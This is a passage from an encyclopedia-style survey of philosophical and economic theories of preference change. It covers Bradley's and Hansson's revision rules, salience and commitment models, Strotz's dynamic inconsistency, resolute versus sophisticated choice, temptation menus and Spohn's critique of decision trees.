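The rule applies only if the agent's conditional preferences are *rigid*, meaning that her preferences on the supposition that a given Aᵢ is true do not change. The diner's are rigid because she doesn't care whether her brother comes, whichever food she supposes they will eat. If she had stopped liking Afghan food because he was rude to her over an Afghan dinner, she might now mind his company at Afghan dinners in particular, in which case the rule would give the wrong answer. Bradley proves that an agent who satisfies the axioms of Jeffrey's theory and whose conditional preferences are rigid must revise by generalised conditioning. He doesn't claim that conditional preferences are always rigid. For example, someone who learns about the effects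 of heavy drinking by drinking heavily may find that other attitudes have changed too.

The examples in Bradley's 2007 paper all begin with a change of belief, as when someone learns that red wine is good for the heart. But the equations also allow the desirabilities of the Aᵢ to change by themselves, so Bradley has since applied the equations to changes that begin with desire.

### Does Bradley's rule need a measure of similarity?

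Grüne-Yanoff objects that generalised conditioning can't solve the original problem of the three restaurants. If the diner's beliefs stay the same, the second equation reduces to

Des\*(X) = Des(X) + Σ [Des\*(Aᵢ) − Des(Aᵢ)] × P(Aᵢ given X)

This equation shows how her new tastes in food affect the desirability of her brother's coming. But if X is one of the restaurants in the partition, the equation only sets the restaurant's new desirability equal to itself. She must therefore decide where Bangladeshi food belongs in her ranking before she can use the rule. Bradley offers no measure of how similar two desirability functions are, so he can't tell her to choose the ranking closest to her old one.

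Grüne-Yanoff tries to supply such a measure. One option is to add up how much each desirability changes. Suppose the diner's old desirabilities for Afghan, Bangladeshi and Chinese were 3, 2 and 1, and that she uses the same three numbers for her new ranking. The rankings in the table then give 1, 3, 2; 2, 1, 3; and 1, 2, 3. The total change is 4 each time, so this measure doesn't exclude even the ranking that reverses all her preferences.

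Another option is to count the alternatives that need a new desirability. This gives the same result as Hansson's rule for three restaurants but not for four. If a diner's favourite of four restaurants drops to last place, only that restaurant needs a new desirability, but the diner reverses three preferences. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that counting reversed preferences is the more natural measure.

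He also thinks that a desirability function can leave out relevant information. Suppose two people prefer A to B and B to C, but only one of them has compared A with C directly, and she prefers A. The same desirability function would represent them both. Both then come to prefer C to B, and later B to A. The person who never compared A with C can accept both changes without conflict. The other now prefers A to C, C to B and B to A, and has to give up at least one of these preferences.

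Grüne-Yanoff's objection is convincing if the diner knows only that she now prefers Chinese to Afghan. But people who stop liking a food often know more than that. If she finds Afghan food disgusting and feels the same as before about the other two, she can rank all three without a measure of similarity. Counting reversals is also crude, because reversing a slight preference between two similar curries counts as much as reversing a strong preference for either of them over going hungry.

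A more worrying feature of Bradley's rule is that it excludes no change of mind until someone has chosen the partition. Grüne-Yanoff reports Bradley's later result that generalised conditioning on some partition can lead from any state of mind to any other. Similarly, an economist can fit stable tastes to any behaviour if she may describe the options as finely as she likes.

The two approaches are compatible in some cases. According to *Bayesian update rules and minimal-change preference revision*, if an agent has precise probabilities, a rule of least change for preferences leads to ordinary Bayesian conditioning under suitable conditions. *Preference revision and Bayesian updating* develops a rule of least change in which the agent trusts some of her preferences more than others and holds the more trusted ones fixed.

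### Surprise and salience

Hansson's calculation begins once the diner prefers Chinese to Afghan food, whatever the reason. Her friends may have talked her into it, or she may have been ill after an Afghan meal. Some causes give the calculation no such starting point. If her friends persuade her not to worry about being consistent, for example, they change the standards her ranking has to meet without changing any particular preference.

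In 1984, Cohen and Axelrod built one of the earliest formal models of a cause of preference change. Their agent adopts a policy, observes the results, updates her beliefs, changes her utilities if the results surprise her, and then adjusts the policy. Over a wide range of settings, she produces more than an agent whose utilities stay fixed. This might happen if her beliefs leave out something that affects her output. When a policy turns out better than she expected, she may come to like it for its own sake and keep to it, even though she doesn't understand why it works. Cohen and Axelrod judge her by her output throughout, so their result shows that changing one's utilities can be useful for a fixed purpose. It leaves open whether someone should welcome a change in her purposes.

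Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, trace preferences to reasons. At any time, only some properties of the options are *motivationally salient*, meaning that they influence the agent's preferences. The agent also has a *weighing relation*, which ranks combinations of properties. Of two options, she prefers the one whose combination of salient properties ranks higher. Her preferences change when different properties become salient, while the weighing relation stays the same.

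Suppose a student is choosing between medicine, physics and biology. Medicine has a great professor but little mathematics, physics has a lot of mathematics but no great professor, and biology has neither. The student ranks having both a great professor and a lot of mathematics first, then a great professor alone, then mathematics alone, then neither.

| Salient properties | Her preferences |
|---|---|
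| Professor and mathematics | Medicine over physics, physics over biology |
| Professor only | Medicine over the other two, which are level |
| Mathematics only | Physics over the other two, which are level |
| Neither | All three level |

If a student stops caring who teaches her and starts caring about mathematics, she switches from medicine to physics. This change in salience differs from learning because she may have known all along which course had which property. She can also switch back.

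As Schwarz notes, multi-attribute utility theory, a standard tool of decision analysis, already ranks options by combinations of properties. The new idea is that the relevant properties vary with the context. Dietrich and List use two axioms to limit how preferences can vary with them. First, the agent is indifferent between options that have the same salient properties. Second, her preference between two options does not change when a property that neither has becomes salient. For example, if the student starts to care about living near the sea, and neither medicine nor physics is taught there, she should rank the two as before. Testing this requires some way of finding out what is salient to her other than from her choices, which Dietrich and List leave to psychology.

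Their theory can avoid the objection they raised against stable tastes, that an agent would have too much to rank, because the weighing relation has to compare two combinations of properties only if they can matter to her at the same time. Twenty properties make over a million combinations, but if no more than three are ever salient at once, she needs to rank at most 1,351.

### Can the weighing relation change?

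A student might dislike mathematics so much that she ranks every combination of properties that includes it below having no salient properties at all, while always welcoming a great professor. She will never prefer physics to medicine, whatever becomes salient to her. She may stop minding the mathematics, but she would need a different weighing relation to become an enthusiastic mathematician. Dietrich and List don't describe how she could get one. No principle of rationality seems to forbid such a change, and it is hard to believe that a law of psychology makes it impossible for anyone to come to love mathematics.

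Whether their theory describes *fundamental* change depends on whether the weighing relation is itself a preference. It looks like a preference over combinations of properties, and Dietrich and List later called it one. If it is, the student's preference for physics rests on a deeper preference that stays the same, so the change from medicine to physics isn't fundamental. The change isn't a response to information either, so the theory covers changes that learning can't explain, but it keeps the agent's deepest ranking fixed, as Stigler and Becker did.

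In dynamic preference logic, the deeper ranking can change. Logicians such as Johan van Benthem and Fenrong Liu write formulas for what an agent prefers before and after an event, and treat the event as an operation that reorders the outcomes. Related logics have separate operators for belief and desire. De Jongh and Liu derive preferences from a list of desirable properties in order of priority. The agent compares two options by the first property on the list that only one of them has. With "great professor" first and "mathematics" second, the student ranks medicine above physics and physics above biology. If the two properties change places, physics comes first. Such a list is more restrictive than a weighing relation because no number of lower properties can make up for a higher one. But preferences change only when the list does, so a logician can represent a change in what matters most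 to the student as a change in the list.

These logics describe how an event changes the ranking but don't explain why. According to Cadilhac and colleagues, they also reorder a fixed set of outcomes. To model the woman's discovery of turmeric, a logician must therefore include turmeric from the start, even if she has never heard of it.

### Commitment and experience

Two medical students prefer medicine to physics equally strongly. Early in the course, they see a patient die. They already knew that patients die and had a good idea of what seeing it would be like, so they learn nothing relevant. One switches to physics and the other stays. The philosophers Strohmaier and Messerli explain the difference by how *committed* each student was to the preference.

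Commitment here means how hard a preference is to change, not how strong it is. A fickle lover may want someone desperately on Monday and not at all on Wednesday. Most people only weakly prefer having $1,010 in the bank to having $1,000, but it would take something like a religious conversion to reverse that preference.

In the model, an experience consists of a suggested preference and an intensity. The patient's death suggests preferring physics to medicine, with intensity 7. The model then works in two steps.

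1. Among the consistent rankings that include the suggested preference, find the one with the lowest *cost*, which is the sum of the agent's commitments to all the preferences she would have to give up.
2. If the intensity of the experience is greater than this cost, she adopts that ranking. Otherwise nothing changes.

The student who switches has a commitment of 6 to preferring medicine, which is less than 7. The student who stays has a commitment of 8. Both rank biology last, so they can swap medicine and physics in their rankings without changing the rest of the order.

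The first step resembles Hansson's rule of least change, except that preferences count for more the more committed the agent is to them. Under this rule, other preferences can protect a weakly held one. Suppose a third student ranks medicine first, biology second and physics last. Her commitment to medicine over physics is also 6, and she has commitments of 2 to medicine over biology and 3 to biology over physics. To put physics above medicine, she could move medicine to the bottom, which reverses preferences with a total commitment of 6 + 2 = 8, or move physics to the top, which reverses preferences with a total of 6 + 3 = 9. Both totals are more than 7, so she stays in medicine, even though her commitment to medicine over physics is no stronger than that of the student who left.

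This change can be fundamental, unlike a change in salience, because Strohmaier and Messerli apply the model directly to fundamental preferences. They think commitment helps people finish what they start. A student who reconsidered her degree after every small annoyance would never graduate. Commitment in their sense prevents a preference from changing, whereas some rules for choosing under foreseen change require an agent to keep to a plan after her preference has changed.

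The main difficulty is measurement. If researchers infer the students' commitments from what they did, the model fits any outcome, because they would infer a commitment below 7 for any student who left and at least 7 for any who stayed. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest estimating intensity separately, by how pleasant or unpleasant the experience was. This would help, but the model also requires that intensity and commitment be on the same scale and that intensities be comparable between people. Strohmaier and Messerli accept that both assumptions need empirical support.

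A weaker test could avoid some of these problems. If a student keeps her preference after a very distressing experience, a milder experience that suggests the same change shouldn't reverse it later, unless her commitments have changed in between. To check this, researchers would only need to know which of the two experiences was more intense for her.

Gradual changes of taste might well fail this test. Cadilhac and colleagues mention people who become vegetarians for their health, miss bacon at first and slowly lose their taste for it. The smoker's craving likewise turned into an aversion over months, possibly without a single intense day. In the commitment model, weak experiences have no cumulative effect. To explain these cases, Strohmaier and Messerli would have to suppose that the commitment faded, and they leave open what makes commitments grow or fade.

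## What should an agent do when it foresees that its preferences will change?

Some changes of preference are easy to predict, so the agent has to decide in advance what to do about them. Pettigrew (2021) gives an example in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*. At 1 pm, someone who has worked all morning would like to spend five minutes on social media. She would rather not log on than stay for thirty minutes. But she knows that once she logs on she will want to stay for thirty minutes, and that she will regret it as soon as she logs off.

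| Time | Her preferences if she logs on, best first |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | Five minutes, none, thirty minutes |
| 1:05 | Thirty minutes, five minutes, none |
| 1:31 | Five minutes, none, thirty minutes |

If she never logs on, her preferences stay as they were at 1:00.

A foreseen change in preferences is a case of *dynamic inconsistency*, in which an agent plans to do something later but prefers otherwise when the time comes, without having learned anything new. Decision theorists distinguish three ways of dealing with it.

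A *naive* agent ignores the coming change. She plans to stay for five minutes, logs on, and stays for thirty, which is the worst outcome by her preferences at both 1:00 and 1:31.

A *sophisticated* agent takes the change into account when she plans. She uses backward induction, predicting her 1:05 choice from the preferences she will have then, and concludes that if she logs on, she will spend thirty minutes online. At 1:00 she prefers not logging on to that, so she stays off.

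A *resolute* agent plans to log on for five minutes and keeps to the plan, although at 1:05 she would prefer to stay. She is the only one of the three who gets what she most wanted at 1:00.

The agent might also change the options she will have later. Suppose that at 12:59 she can install an app that will log her off after five minutes. A sophisticated agent will install it if she prefers five minutes logged on, less the cost of the app, to staying off.

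### Why plans break down

The economist Robert Strotz believed he was the first to analyse this problem. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, describes someone who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over a period from 0 to T. At time τ she wants the plan that maximises

∫ λ(t − τ) × u[C(t), t] dt

where C(t) is how much she consumes at time t, u is the utility she gets from it then, and λ is a *discount function*, which gives less weight to utility the further away it is. Strotz separates this from a concern with particular dates. He might care especially about drinking champagne next September 26 because it is his birthday. That concern is part of u, and it won't change as the day approaches. The weight he gives to September 26 because it is still some months away may well change.

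Now take two future dates, t₁ and t₂. Seen from τ, their weights stand in the ratio λ(t₁ − τ) to λ(t₂ − τ). If this ratio shifts as τ advances, she will want to move consumption from one date to the other, and so abandon her plan. The ratio stays the same only if λ has the form

λ(s) = k^s

for some constant k, where s is the distance in time. The ratio is then k^(t₁ − t₂), and τ has dropped out. This is *exponential discounting*, or discounting at a constant rate. In Strotz's illustration, a person dividing her spending between 1957 and 1958 then makes the same decision in 1956 as she would make in 1957.

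*Present bias* is the most familiar departure from this form. The usual model comes from Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, who gave utility in the present a weight of 1 and utility n periods later a weight of β × δⁿ, with β below 1. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) describes it as the most widely used special case of Strotz's model.

Present bias can produce the preferences in the table at 1:00 and 1:05. Let β be 0.6 and δ be 1. Suppose the first five minutes online are worth 1, the next twenty-five are worth 8, and the work she misses by staying will cost her 10 in the evening. At 1:00 only the first five minutes count as the present, so the values are

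Five minutes: 1

None: 0

Thirty minutes: 1 + 0.6 × (8 − 10) = −0.2

At 1:05 the next twenty-five minutes now count as the present, while the evening is still in the future. Staying is worth 8 − 0.6 × 10 = 2 more than logging off, so she stays.

Suppose instead that she discounts exponentially and gives the evening 0.6 of the weight of 1:05. Staying is again worth 8 − 6 = 2 at 1:05. At 1:00 it is worth 2 times some positive number, so from the start she plans to stay for thirty minutes. If the weight is 0.9 instead, staying is worth 8 − 9 = −1, so she plans to log off and does. An exponential discounter does what she planned, however impatient she is.

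A good deal of evidence suggests that people and other animals aren't exponential discounters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments suggesting that subjects often prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one while both are some way off, but switch to the smaller one when it is close.

Strotz thought that someone who notices this about herself has two options. One is *precommitment*, restricting her later choices or attaching a penalty to them. In the example, at 12:59 the five minutes are still in the future and are worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so she should be willing to accept any immediate loss below 0.6 to install the app. Strotz himself had his university pay his salary over twelve months instead of nine, though he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. He also mentions that the US Army used to offer volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted,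 which suited people who wanted the discipline of the army but wanted it to start later.

The other option is *consistent planning*, which means choosing the best plan among those she will actually follow. Hammond later called this sophisticated choice. Strotz thought people would always rather precommit if they could be certain of the future. He suggested that they don't precommit more often because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have, and that they will even pay to keep their options open.

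### Choices that fit no ranking

In Strotz's model, tastes change merely because time passes, whereas in Pettigrew's example the agent causes the change by logging on to social media. Peter Hammond's 1976 treatment covers both cases because it does not depend on what causes the change in preferences. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, describes Hammond's main example, a person who would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop, but who knows that by then he will prefer to go on. The decision tree has the same shape as the one for Pettigrew's example. A naive person becomes an addict, while a sophisticated one never starts.

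Hammond also asked whether such agents' choices could come from any single ranking of the outcomes. Suppose we offer the social media user two outcomes at a time.

- If the site will go down at 1:05, she can have five minutes or none, and she takes five.
- If the site keeps everyone logged on for half an hour, she can have thirty minutes or none, and she takes none.
- If someone else has already logged her on, she can have five minutes or thirty, and at 1:05 she takes thirty.

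So she chooses thirty over five, five over none, and none over thirty. No ranking fits all three choices. She makes the same choices whether she is naive or sophisticated, since the two methods differ only when all three outcomes are available. Hammond calls such choices "incoherent" in a summary in the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*. He showed that, under certain assumptions, naive and sophisticated choice are coherent only when they coincide. A resolute agent who can make her plan at 1:00 takes five minutes over thirty in the last case, so all her choices fit her 1:00 ranking.

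Because the sophisticated agent is incoherent, losing an option she was never going to take can change what she does. With all three outcomes available, she stays off the site. If she hears that it will go down at 1:05, she logs on, even though the outage removes only the option of staying for thirty minutes.

Changes in a person's tastes can't always be detected from what she consumes. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which the naive and sophisticated plans for consuming a single good agree, and under which some utility function with fixed tastes represents the plan they share.

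### When there is no best plan

Consistent planning assumes that, among the plans the agent would follow, one is best. There may be no best plan when she has infinitely many options. Suppose that on Monday a woman decides how much cash to leave in a drawer, up to 100 dollars. If she finds less than 50 dollars there on Tuesday, she will leave it alone, and if she finds 50 or more, she will spend it all. On Monday she wants as much as possible to be left on Wednesday. Leaving 49.99 dollars is better than leaving 49, but if she can divide money as finely as she likes, no amount is best, because she can always leave slightly more and still stay below 50.

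One could repair this example by assuming that on Tuesday she is indifferent about spending exactly 50 dollars, and so does what she wanted on Monday. This may not work with a longer series of choices, because if she is indifferent on Wednesday, she may have wanted on Monday to break the tie one way and on Tuesday to break it the other. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that the model of present bias has this problem whenever there are more than three periods, consumption can vary continuously, and the agent would always like to commit herself to some slightly different path from the one she will take.

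Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari, who discovered the problem in 1973, proposed treating the agent at each date as a separate player in a game. They looked for a *Nash equilibrium* instead of the best plan. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only her own strategy.

In the social media example, the only equilibrium is for the 1:00 self to stay off and for the 1:05 self to stay on if the 1:00 self logs on. Logging on for just five minutes is not an equilibrium, because the 1:05 self would not log off. If the 1:00 self stays off, the 1:05 self has nothing to decide and any strategy would do for her, but a strategy of logging off would give the 1:00 self a reason to log on. Equilibrium and sophisticated choice therefore agree in a simple tree like this one. In harder problems, an equilibrium may exist even when no best plan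 does, because each self only has to be satisfied with her own strategy given what the others do. The equilibrium need not be what any of them would have chosen for the whole period. There may also be several equilibria, in which case the agent needs another way to choose among them.

### The case for keeping a resolution

In Peleg and Yaari's model, each self treats the others as strangers it cannot trust. The philosopher Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), argued that a rational person can do better. Comparing the sophisticated agent with the resolute agent shows why. The sophisticated agent spends no time on social media, even though the table shows that she prefers five minutes to none at 1:00, 1:05 and 1:31. She could have had those five minutes without an app, by logging on and then logging off.

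It is hard to explain why she should log off at 1:05. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, reports McClennen's answer that the later self has an incentive to keep the earlier self's resolution when doing so is best for the selves taken together. But by 1:05 she has already had her five minutes. She can no longer choose never to have logged on, so it seems irrelevant that she would have disliked that more than logging off now. Of the two options she has left, she prefers to stay. Moving from thirty minutes to five would suit the 1:00 self but not the 1:05 self, so mutual benefit doesn't favor either option.

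Strotz had already rejected the idea that someone should obey a plan just because it was once the best. Pettigrew objects that resolute choice, taken strictly, would forbid anyone to form new preferences and act on them. Once a person could plan her whole life, she would have to choose the plan she liked best at that moment and follow it until she died. A defender can reply that people should resist only temporary changes, but then she needs a reason to favour the preferences held before and after a change over those held during it.

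The philosopher David Gauthier tried to give an argument that favours none of them. He held that we should judge whole methods of deliberation by how well they serve the agent, and then call an act rational if it follows from the best method. Under his method, an agent who has made a resolution compares how well she will do if she keeps it with how well she would have done if she had never made it. Without a resolution, the social media user would have stayed off. If she keeps her resolution, she gets five minutes. Even at 1:05 she thinks five minutes better than none, so by Gauthier's method she should log off.

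Johanna Thoma, in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017), argues that this doesn't work for temptation. Gauthier devised his method for cases like one in which a farmer helps another with his harvest because the second has assured him of help in return. The second farmer's preferences never change. He would most like to get help and give none, but he also does better as someone whose assurances others can believe, and he can see this at any time. The social media user has no such fixed standard. The best method by her 1:00 preferences is one that gets her offline at 1:05, but the best by her 1:05 preferences is one that has her resolve to stay for thirty minutes and do so. Thoma concludes that if preferences are the standard of rationality, nobody can say that Gauthier's method serves this agent best.

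In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day. She will have the money hours before she is due to drink, and she can keep it whether she drinks or not. Gauthier and McClennen also accept that, if she was right to form the intention, she should drink the toxin, a consequence of their view that many people find hard to believe.

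Most people who have decided to log off find that they can still stay, so a resolution does not usually remove the tempting option. In *Rational self-commitment* (2007), Bruno Verbeek discusses Scott Shapiro's suggestion that a man who genuinely decides to go home no longer has the option of going into the bar. If a decision had this effect, it would work like the app, and sophisticated choice would already recommend making it.

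It also doesn't help much to say that breaking a resolution today may well make tomorrow's resolutions harder to keep. If she cares enough about that at 1:05, she should log off. But then she no longer prefers to stay once she has counted all the consequences, and a sophisticated agent would log off too.

Michael Bratman gives more weight to how the agent will see her choice when she has finished. At 1:31 she will be sorry if she stayed and glad if she didn't, and Bratman thinks a rational planner takes this into account, though he allows that some regret is misguided. This explains why the 1:05 preference might count for less than the others. It also makes her reason for logging off depend more on what she will prefer later than on having made a plan.

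Thoma suggests instead that the agent's preference at 1:05 may misrepresent what she really cares about. If what she cares about hasn't changed, she should log off for that reason, and no argument about resolutions is needed. If it has changed, the original problem remains. In the terms of the standard theory, this treats temptation as a failure of accuracy instead of stability.

Being a person who keeps resolutions is clearly useful. A sophisticated agent who knows that she keeps her resolutions should predict that she will log off, and should therefore log on. But McClennen has not shown that she would be making a mistake if she changed her mind at 1:05. Spohn, in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, thinks that resolute and sophisticated choice are each reasonable in some cases, and that decision trees leave out the information we would need to tell which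 is reasonable in a given case.

### Temptation without a change of preference

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer describe the same behaviour with one set of preferences. Their agent ranks *menus*, which are sets of options from which she will choose later. In the standard theory, a menu is exactly as good as the best thing on it, so removing the other options can't help. In a model that Gul and Pesendorfer published in 2001, removing an option can help because resisting it takes effort. The value of a menu A is

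W(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y each range over the options in A. The function u measures how good an option is when it is the only one, and v measures how tempting it is. From the menu, the agent chooses the option with the highest u + v. The difference between the v of the most tempting option and the v of the one she chooses is her *cost of self-control*.

Suppose that five minutes online has u = 10 and v = 0, and thirty minutes has u = 2. The table gives the values of three menus for a mild and a strong temptation.

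| Menu | Thirty minutes has v = 5 | Thirty minutes has v = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes only | 10 | 10 |
| Thirty minutes only | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 10 − 5 = 5 | 14 − 12 = 2 |

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to log on, and foresees that she will be tempted to stay on for more than five minutes. Logging off after five minutes is worth 10, minus the effort of resisting. When the temptation is mild, the effort is 5, so she logs off and gets 10 − 5 = 5. When it is strong, resisting would leave her with 10 − 12 = −2, so she gives in and gets 2. If staying off is worth 4 and involves no temptation, she will log on in the first case and stay off in the second.

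With the strong temptation, she behaves just like Strotz's sophisticated agent. With the mild one, she would give up as much as 5 for the app even though she would log off without it, whereas Strotz's agent would give up nothing for it if she knew she was going to log off anyway. Her willingness to give something up seems true to life. Someone on a diet may ask for the biscuits to be put away although she is sure she won't eat them.

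Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) show which rankings of menus fit Strotz's theory. The main condition is that a menu made by combining two others must be exactly as good as one of them. The 2001 model requires only that the combined menu rank no higher than the better of the two and no lower than the worse. Both conditions exclude someone who prefers a menu of soup and salad to a menu with only one of them because she doesn't yet know which she will want. So the theory can't describe people who, as Strotz observed, pay to keep their options open.

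The self-control model can also approximate Strotz's as closely as one likes. If one multiplies v by a large enough number, resisting temptation lowers the agent's utility so much that it always takes the most tempting option. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that no finite set of choices could distinguish Strotz's agent from one of these approximations. The approximations also remain well defined in the problems where Peleg and Yaari found that a best plan may not exist.

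The two theories nevertheless disagree about whether the app is good for her. If her preferences change, the app helps her at 1:00 and thwarts her at 1:05, so an economist has to decide which self to favour. On Gul and Pesendorfer's reading, she has the same ranking at both times. When the temptation is strong, she ranks five minutes with the app first, thirty minutes without it second, and five minutes by willpower third, so the app makes her better off throughout.

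This approach is one way of describing options more finely, since it distinguishes stopping after five minutes because of the app from stopping by willpower. But Gul and Pesendorfer's conditions on menus make it much easier to refute than unrestricted redescription. A mentalist will still want to know what she thinks when the app logs her off at 1:05. If her ranking is fixed, she should be glad she installed it. If she is only sorry, her preferences have probably changed, though her choices at 1:05 may not reveal the change.

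### Are changing preferences irrational?

*If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (Doody 2019) begins with someone who pays a nickel to swap her banana for an apple, then another nickel to swap back. She ends up with her original banana and ten cents less. Her trades resemble Alex's trades in computers, except that Alex's preferences were circular at every moment, while hers may be orderly at each moment and change only between trades. According to the *exploitation argument*, changing preferences are irrational because other people can use them to take an agent's money.

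Ainslie's *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing* reports a version of the argument aimed at people who don't discount exponentially. A trader could buy goods from such people when they value them too little, and sell the goods back when their valuations rise. Not every such pair of trades shows a fault. Someone who sells a payment due next year for cash today, and buys it back for more when it falls due, has in effect taken out a loan. An impatient exponential discounter might gladly do the same. The trades show that a person is irrational only if they leave her with something she could have had for less, as in the case of the banana.

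The money-pump argument works best against naive agents. If the owner of the banana foresees that she will want it back after trading it away, she can see that she would end up with the same banana and ten cents less, so she refuses the first trade. A resolute agent might make the first trade and refuse the second. Neither agent loses money to the trader, even though both have changing preferences.

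Sophistication doesn't protect an agent from every loss. The social media user pays for the app, and someone could make a living by selling it to her. By her preferences at 1:00, she has paid for something she could have had for free, since she could have logged on and off without the app. But at 12:59 she knew that she would not log off without it, so buying it was the best she could do. It is therefore hard to say when she was irrational.

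The philosopher Brian Hedden would say that there was no such point. He defends *time-slice rationality*, the view that every basic requirement of rationality concerns how an agent's attitudes and choices fit together at one moment. The main argument for it is that rationality should depend on the agent's own perspective when she acts. What she wanted last week is not part of what she wants now, and she may not remember it. Hedden also holds that a person should treat her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times as she treats her beliefs about other people's attitudes. If one housemate pays a repairman to turn the heating up and another pays him to turn it down, he profits from their disagreement, but neither housemate is irrational. For Hedden, the same is true of the woman who pays for the apple in the morning and the banana in the afternoon.

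Most people would still think her foolish, and Doody tries to explain why they would even if Hedden is right. He compares two game shows. In the first, a contestant knows which of two boxes holds a beach holiday and which holds a skiing holiday. She slightly prefers the beach, so she puts a 50-dollar voucher in that box. Then she changes her mind and takes the skiing holiday without the voucher. In the second, she doesn't know which box holds the holiday she prefers. Because it was placed by a die roll, one box has a five-in-six chance of holding it, so she puts the voucher there. The holiday turns out to be in the other box, and she takes that one without the voucher.

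Both contestants end up 50 dollars worse off than they might have been, though both made a sensible bet. Putting the voucher in the beach box was reasonable as long as the first contestant thought it at least as likely as not that she would still prefer the beach. Yet only the first contestant seems irrational. Doody explains this by saying that people want to be able to tell flattering but believable stories about themselves, partly because others look for steady and predictable partners. The first contestant could have taken the beach holiday and the voucher without anyone knowing that she had wavered, whereas the second had no way to hide her bad luck. Hedden can agree that the first contestant may have made a mistake, because choosing the skiing holiday fails to serve a desire she has at that moment.

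If Doody is right, the difference between the two contestants should shrink when the first announces her change of heart before she chooses, since she then has nothing to hide. But it might not, because the audience could still wonder why she couldn't make up her mind a minute earlier. A change of mind over a minute, with no apparent cause, may also make people suspect that she never had much of a preference. They would be much less inclined to criticise someone who booked a skiing holiday at thirty and forfeited the deposit at sixty because she had come to prefer the beach.

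## Does a decision tree hold enough information to settle such choices?

Sophisticated and resolute choice both start from a tree that shows what the agent could do at each point and what she would want when she got there. Spohn argues that two decisions can share such a tree and still call for different choices. If he is right, no rule that uses only the tree can give the correct choice in both.

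### Trees of selves

A *local decision model* describes an agent at one moment by her options, her probabilities and her utilities. One local model can't represent a change in preferences, so Spohn defines a *global decision model*, which is a tree with a local model at every point where the agent chooses. An ordinary decision tree only lists the options at these points. In a global model, the agent can have different probabilities and utilities at 1:05 than at 1:00.

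Spohn finds this structure in all the standard treatments of foreseen preference change. Strotz's trees have no points of chance, because he assumed that people know for certain how their tastes will change. Hammond attached an arbitrary ranking to each point of choice, and Peleg and Yaari's game has a player at each one. McClennen used the same trees to defend resolute choice, but he also had to assume that all the agents in a tree are stages of one person, because separate players couldn't make each other's decisions in advance. This assumption holds in every case of foreseen preference change, so we can't use it to decide when to be resolute and when to be sophisticated.

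### A medical test and a forgotten train time

Spohn's first pair of stories involves changes of belief. In one, a man has a 0.5 probability of having a serious disease. The treatment works well if he has the disease but causes unpleasant side effects if he doesn't. A test that costs almost nothing has a 50 per cent chance of giving a definite result, with positive and negative results equally likely. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.

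In the other story, he has to catch a train tomorrow that leaves at either 8 or 11, and he thinks the two times are equally likely. He can't find out more, but he can easily write both times down tonight. If he doesn't, there is a 50 per cent chance that by morning he will have forgotten one of them and be sure of the other. He is equally likely to forget either one.

The utilities are the same in both stories.

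| | He has the disease, or the train leaves at 8 | He is healthy, or the train leaves at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Have the treatment, or go early | 2 | −2 |
| Refuse treatment, or go late | −10 | 2 |

While he is unsure, having the treatment or going early has an expected utility of 0, and the alternative has −4. Refusing the test and writing down the times both leave him unsure, so each has an expected utility of 0. Taking the test and leaving the times unwritten both give him a 0.25 chance of becoming sure of the first state, a 0.25 chance of becoming sure of the second, and a 0.5 chance of staying unsure. Yet he should obviously take the test and write down the times. Spohn concludes that the tree lacks the information needed to choose.

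The arithmetic doesn't support this conclusion. Spohn stipulates that the man becomes sure only of what is true. With these joint probabilities, allowing his beliefs to change is worth

0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1

This is the right answer for the test. It would also be right for the train if he could only ever forget the false time, but ordinary forgetting has nothing to do with when the train leaves. Suppose the two are independent. If he wakes up sure of 8, he goes early, which is worth 0 on average. If he wakes up sure of 11, he goes late, which is worth −4 on average. Leaving the times unwritten is therefore worth

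0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−4) + 0.5 × 0 = −1

So he should write them down.

Spohn defines the first local model to include the man's present probabilities for every later point of chance. One of these is the probability that the train will leave at 8 if he wakes up sure that it will, which is 1 on Spohn's stipulation and 0.5 if forgetting is independent of the timetable. The two stories therefore have different trees, and sophisticated choice gives the sensible answer in both. If he could forget only the false time, the trees would be the same, but then forgetting would be as useful as a test and he would have no reason to write anything down.

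The stories do refute a cruder rule, which is to value each later choice by the beliefs he will have when he makes it. Once he is sure of either departure time, he will expect to get 2, whether or not he is right. By this rule, leaving the times unwritten is worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, the same as taking the test.

### The reflection principle

In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a condition that separates the two stories. His *reflection principle* requires that

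P₀(A given that P₁(A) = x) = x

where P₀ is the agent's probability function now and P₁ is her probability function later. If she supposes that tomorrow she will give rain a probability of 0.9, then on that supposition she should give it 0.9 today. The patient satisfies the principle, since he thinks that if the test makes him sure he has the disease, he has it. The traveller violates it. Supposing that he will wake up sure of an 8 o'clock train, he still gives that train a probability of 0.5.

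Spohn built the train story to satisfy the *iteration principle*, which he takes to be an equivalent condition. Under this principle, a present probability is the weighted average of the possible future ones. The traveller satisfies it, because 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. But his possible future probabilities can average to his present one even if they are no guide to the timetable, so the two principles aren't equivalent here.

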